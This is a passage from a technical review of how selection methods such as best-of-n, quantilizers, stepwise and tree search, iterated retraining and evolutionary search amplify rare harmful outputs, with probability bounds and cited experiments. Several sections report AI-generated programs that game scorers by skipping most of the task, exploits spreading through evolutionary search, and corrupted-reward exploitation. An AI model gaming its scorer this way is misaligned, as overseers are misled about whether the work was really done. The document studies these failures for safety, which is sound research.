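A fixed cap gives up most of the benefit of a large n. With normally distributed scores, the mean score is 1.77 standard deviations for best-of-16 and 3.85 for best-of-10,000. A quantilizer with a cap of 16, which picks at random from the top sixteenth, has a mean score of 1.97. Drawing 10,000 candidates instead of 16 therefore adds only 0.2 standard deviations if the cap stays at 16. By Taylor's theorem, no other rule with the same cap has a higher expected score. Any rule that matches the mean score of best-of-10,000 must have a cap of more than 6,000.

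The rules also differ in how much score they obtain for a given amount of risk. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses an example with three outputs, with base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Suppose the model also has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output that is wrongly scored 1. The table gives the mean score from the three ordinary outputs and the amplification factor of the harmful one. For the soft and pessimistic rules, the figures are the limits as n grows.

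| Rule | Mean score | Factor for the harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.09 | 1 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.53 | 16 |
| Random pick from the top sixteenth | 0.69 | 16 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.05 | 0.64 | 18 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.25 | 0.46 | 22 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.80 | 64 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 120 |

Here plain best-of-16 beats soft best-of-n at λ = 0.25 on both measures, and it needs far fewer draws. Soft best-of-n at λ = 0.1 scores about as well as best-of-64 but amplifies the harm almost twice as much, because exponential weights favour the one output with an inflated score. With other scores, the ranking of these methods could change.

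Plain best-of-n with ten million draws would return the harmful output almost every time, so any of these rules is much safer at that scale. But an operator mainly concerned with rare harm can get most of that protection by keeping n small. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever operators do not need quality to hold up as n grows.

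## Repeated and adaptive selection, where the factor compounds

The proof of the factor-of-n bound assumes that each candidate, taken alone, follows the base distribution. This assumption fails when a procedure selects more than once and each selection affects what the model generates next. For example, an agent might draw four candidates for its first action, carry out the highest-scoring one, then draw four candidates for its second action. The second set depends on the first action, which the scorer chose. Wachi and colleagues therefore limit their results to choosing among complete, independently drawn trajectories, and exclude stepwise procedures such as beam search and Monte Carlo tree search.

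### Choosing whole sequences or single steps

Suppose a task takes T = 20 steps and n is 4. The operator can generate four complete sequences and keep the best one, or pick the best of four candidates at every step. Both methods generate 80 steps, but they have very different caps. Choosing among complete sequences makes a harmful sequence at most 4 times as likely. Choosing at every step can multiply the probability of each step by up to 4. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the cap becomes

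nᵀ = 4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹².

The union bound gives the same result. Suppose the model continued all four candidates at every step, not just the winner. The resulting tree would contain nᵀ = 4²⁰ complete sequences, each of which, taken alone, would follow the base distribution. Stepwise selection returns one of these sequences, so it returns a harmful one with probability at most nᵀ × p.

The table shows the worst case for a single harmful 20-step plan, where the scorer ranks the harmful option highest at every step.

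| Base chance of each step | Base chance of the whole plan | Best of 4 complete sequences | Best of 4 at each step | Stepwise amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 27% | 290,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

The factor gets close to nᵀ only when every step is unusual, and such a plan remains practically impossible even after selection. A plan made of ordinary steps is more dangerous because its probability rises from one in a million to 27%, even though its factor is far below nᵀ. This requires the scorer to rank the harmful option highest at all 20 steps, which is plausible if each step looks like progress on the task.

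An operator can lower the cap by selecting less often. If the model produces a 20-step output by choosing the best of four candidates for each five-step block, it makes four selections, and the cap is 4⁴, or 256. With ten-step blocks it makes two selections, and the cap is 4², or 16. The model generates 80 steps in either case.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares rejecting whole sequences with rejecting single steps as ways to sample from a better distribution than the base model's. It points out that a target distribution can be at most twice as likely as the base model to take any given step and still be 2ᵀ times as likely to produce some complete sequence of T steps. For 20 steps, rejecting whole sequences would then take about a million draws per accepted output, while rejecting single steps would take only a few dozen, given a perfect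 scorer for partial outputs. This efficiency makes stepwise selection attractive but also risky, because a faulty scorer can lead it to rare harmful sequences with just as few draws.

### Harm that takes a single step

Many harms need only one bad action, such as deleting a database. For these, the cap of nᵀ is far too pessimistic. Let h be an upper limit on the base chance that the next step is harmful, in every situation the agent can reach without having caused harm. By the union bound, best-of-n picks a harmful action at any one step with probability at most nh. Adding this up over T steps gives a total risk of at most

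T × n × h.

With T = 20, n = 4 and h = 10⁻⁹, the limit is 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is h multiplied by the 80 steps the model generates.

The two limits are ends of a range. Suppose a harm requires at least m unusual steps, each with a base chance of at most h in every situation. There are C(T, m) ways to place m steps among T, where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from T, so the total risk is at most

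C(T, m) × (nh)ᵐ.

The bound is Tnh if the harm needs only one step (m = 1) and nᵀ × hᵀ if it needs all T steps (m = T). If a harm needs three steps out of 20, and each has a base chance of one in 1,000, best-of-4 selection at each step raises the limit by a factor of 4³, or 64, from about 1.14 in a million to 73 in a million.

Establishing h is the hard part because it has to hold even in situations the base model rarely enters. Suppose an agent with administrator access runs a destructive command once in 1,000 steps, and an agent without it never does. If the base model almost never acquires this access, h will look tiny in ordinary test runs. A scorer that rewards gaining access will lead the agent into those situations, where h is one in 1,000 and the limit Tnh is 8%. Testing agents from prepared states partway through a task, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do, can reveal this problem,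 but only in the states the testers prepare.

### Tree search

Tree search explores several partial outputs at once. Beam search, a common form, keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, samples several continuations of each, and discards all but the highest-scoring. If each partial output gets at most m continuations at each of T steps, the full tree with nothing discarded would contain at most mᵀ complete outputs, so the amplification factor is at most mᵀ however many partial outputs the search keeps.

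Other kinds of tree search decide where to draw more samples as they go, so no fixed n describes them. A weaker cap applies if the operator limits the total number of sampled steps to B and every step is an unaltered draw from the base model. Using the third candidate at some point in the tree takes at least three draws there, so the limit on draws also limits how many complete outputs the search can reach. For a task of T steps, that number is at most C(B, T), which is therefore the cap on the amplification factor. For 80 sampled steps and a 20-step task, the cap is 3.5 × 10¹⁸, about three million times the cap for best-of-4 at each step. A search can approach this cap by redrawing each step until the harmful option appears and then moving on. Such a search would complete the plan made of one-in-two steps more than 99.99% of the time.

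For single-step harms, the limit is still B × h, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ in the earlier example, because each of the B draws is harmful with probability at most h.

Recent theory on beam search addresses problem solving rather than harm. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of samples its method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) examines when extra search stops helping. It treats best-of-n as beam search with a depth of one and studies overestimation, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to belong to an overrated candidate. Beam search repeats this selection at every step.

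The program can also discard every good partial output, after which it can't recover. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) derives a lower limit on how likely this is. The limit is the chance that all the viable partial outputs score below some line, multiplied by the chance that enough dead ends score above it to fill the beam. Suppose there are two viable partial outputs and 30 dead ends, the viable ones are better by one standard deviation of the scorer's noise, and the beam has room for four. The chance that the beam contains only dead ends after a single step is then at least 18%. The same calculation would apply if "dead end" meant "harmful", but if the harm is rare, there would seldom be four harmful candidates at once. One harmful partial output would have to survive first and then fill the beam with its continuations.

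Rohatgi and colleagues show how small scoring errors accumulate. In one of their examples, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is valid if it contains no c. The scorer for partial strings is correct except that it slightly overrates those ending in a. If the overestimate is 10% and the string has 1,000 letters, the average number of a's rises from 500 to about 524, an increase of one and a half standard deviations. The string made entirely of a's becomes about 10²⁰ times as likely as it would be with a correct scorer, though it remains extremely unlikely.

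Their remedy, called VGB, sometimes erases the latest step and tries again. They prove that, in the long run, its complete outputs follow the intended distribution even when the scores of partial outputs are somewhat wrong. This can restore a cap that doesn't grow with length. For example, if the intended distribution is the base model's outputs restricted to those that pass a final test, and 1% of base-model outputs pass, no output becomes more than 100 times as likely. Harmful outputs that pass the test can still become up to 100 times as likely, and the cap applies to the intended distribution, which VGB only approximates. The experiments covered tasks such as balancing brackets and writing Python test cases, and did not measure harm.

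### Retraining on the winners

A developer can also apply best-of-n repeatedly by training the model to imitate its own winners, then selecting from the new model and training again. Sessa and colleagues observe that best-of-n applied to a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² applied to the original. After one round, the fraction of outputs below rank u is uⁿ, and after a second round it is (uⁿ)ⁿ. If the imitation is perfect, k rounds therefore have a cap of

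nᵏ.

Three rounds at n = 16 are equivalent to best-of-4,096, although the scorer never compares more than 16 answers at a time. For a harm with a base probability of one in a million, the bound is 0.4% after three rounds and 6.6% after four. After five, it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability. Sessa and colleagues suggest using n = 2 and repeating many times, which caps the factor at 1,024 after ten rounds. The cap of nᵏ after k rounds also holds if the developer changes the scorer between rounds, since each round multiplies any probability by at most n.

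In practice, the model imitates the winners imperfectly, and the theorem doesn't limit the errors. Even with a perfect scorer, one round of training can move the model a long way. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates a minimum KL divergence between the model and the distribution of winners it trains on. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, best-of-64 with a perfect scorer solves it 47% of the time, so the divergence is at least 1.5 nats. The developer can stop the factor compounding by measuring p again after each round and treating the new model as the base model. Selection from that model can then multiply the new p by at most n, but the developer needs a new set of tests for every round.

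### Evolutionary search and self-revision

Evolutionary search systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keep a population of candidate programs, show some of the best to a language model and prompt it to write improved versions. Self-revision is similar, but the model rewrites a single draft of its own in response to criticism. In both cases, earlier winners become part of the prompt, so later candidates come from a different base distribution. Knowing n and the original p is therefore not enough to bound the risk. Angell and colleagues showed, using paraphrases, that even small changes to a prompt can matter a great deal.

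The probability that a first harmful candidate appears is still limited. Suppose that, until one appears, each new candidate is harmful with probability at most h. A run that generates B candidates then contains a harmful one with probability at most B × h. Copying does not affect this limit, since it can begin only after a harmful candidate has appeared. But h may be far above p. For example, a parent program that skips one safety check may be harmless but make the model much more likely to write a next version that skips the rest.

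Once an exploit of the scorer appears, evolutionary search can spread it to many candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that three of its five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a transaction-scheduling task, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it earned. In plain best-of-n, an operator who discards an exploit can usually return the next-best candidate. After an exploit has spread this far, there may be no good candidate left. The researchers had to drop three runs because all the top programs in those runs used the exploit.

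*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) tries to stop exploits from spreading by having a separate agent inspect each program that passes evaluation and bar any it flags from becoming parents. This helps only with exploits that the agent recognises. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, exploits remained common even though a critique agent had checked each experiment's set-up for known loopholes. One user described a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. *Embedded Agency* adds that adversarial strategies produced by a system's own optimisation may not appear until that optimisation is powerful enough, so a short trial run can be misleading.

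Evolving programs often works only slightly better than sampling them independently. When *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* gave each method the same number of tokens and removed exploits, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on a geometry problem, it won by 23–28%. For many tasks, an operator could therefore sample independently, so that the factor-of-n bound still applies, and lose little performance.

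### Quantilizing over many decisions

Quantilizers have the same problem with repeated decisions. When MIRI announced the quantilizer paper, it noted Taylor's result that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes two decisions and quantilizes each with q = 1/8. If all the hidden cost comes from pairs in which both decisions are in the top eighth, the expected cost can be 64 times that of the base distribution. Quantilizing once over pairs of decisions limits the factor to 8.

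If the hidden cost is a sum of separate costs for each decision, quantilizing each decision is safe in the original sense, because each part grows by at most a factor of 1/q and so the total does too. Taylor has described an extreme case where the cost is not such a sum. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and each choice has a base probability of one half. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros, and after a million of them it runs the result as a program. No single trade is unusual, but one particular sequence could launch a dangerous AI. Taylor does not expect independent quantilizing to produce that sequence, but a limit on each decision can't guarantee safety when the harm depends on how the decisions combine.

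Everitt and colleagues look for a way to quantilize over whole policies, meaning rules for acting in every situation. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, they show that picking at random among high-reward policies can fail. If many routes pass through one state with a falsely high reward, most of the top policies may be different ways of exploiting the same error. Their solution is to choose policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, and to favour those with larger sets. Let δ be the reward threshold, c the maximum number of corrupt states and S the total number of states in the sets. The average reward lost per step is then at most

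1 − δ × (1 − c/S).

With δ = 0.8, one corrupt state and S = 25, the loss is at most 0.23. But in many environments an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, which forces δ close to zero and makes the limit weak. Everitt and colleagues describe this general agent as unsuitable for practical use.

They tested the simpler agent, which picks a high-reward state and stays there, in a small grid world. One tile had a false reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, a standard reinforcement-learning agent earned an average true reward of about 0.01 because it stayed on the false tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one goal tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38 because they had fewer good tiles to pick from. The results varied widely between runs because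 each agent made one random choice and kept to it.

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy studies finite Markov decision processes, which are tasks with a fixed list of states and known probabilities of moving between them. A "quantilal" policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is proportional to the largest factor by which the policy increases the time spent in any state, compared with a trusted policy. Kosoy shows that an algorithm can find this policy exactly in polynomial time if the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The penalty avoids compounding by limiting how often the agent visits each state, instead of how unusual each decision is.

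The guarantee assumes that hidden costs add up over the states visited. It covers harm from a combination of steps only if each state includes the relevant history. Recording every possible history of just 20 choices between two options takes about two million states. A language model would need far more, because it chooses among thousands of tokens at every step.

### Direct measurements of harm

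Two experiments on repeated procedures measure safety directly. In the robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues, the system chose among 75 candidates up to 40 times per attempt, so the cap on amplification is about 10⁷⁵. Yet selection made safety violations rarer on average, even with faulty simulators. The cap is only a worst case, and these violations were already too common to increase by a large factor.

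*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on self-generated data. Safety declined in every model, and the loss appeared to accumulate with each round. Small amplifications could compound to produce this pattern, but further training can also erode a model's earlier safety training without any selection for harm. The experiment does not separate these causes, so it can't show how closely repeated selection approaches nᵏ.
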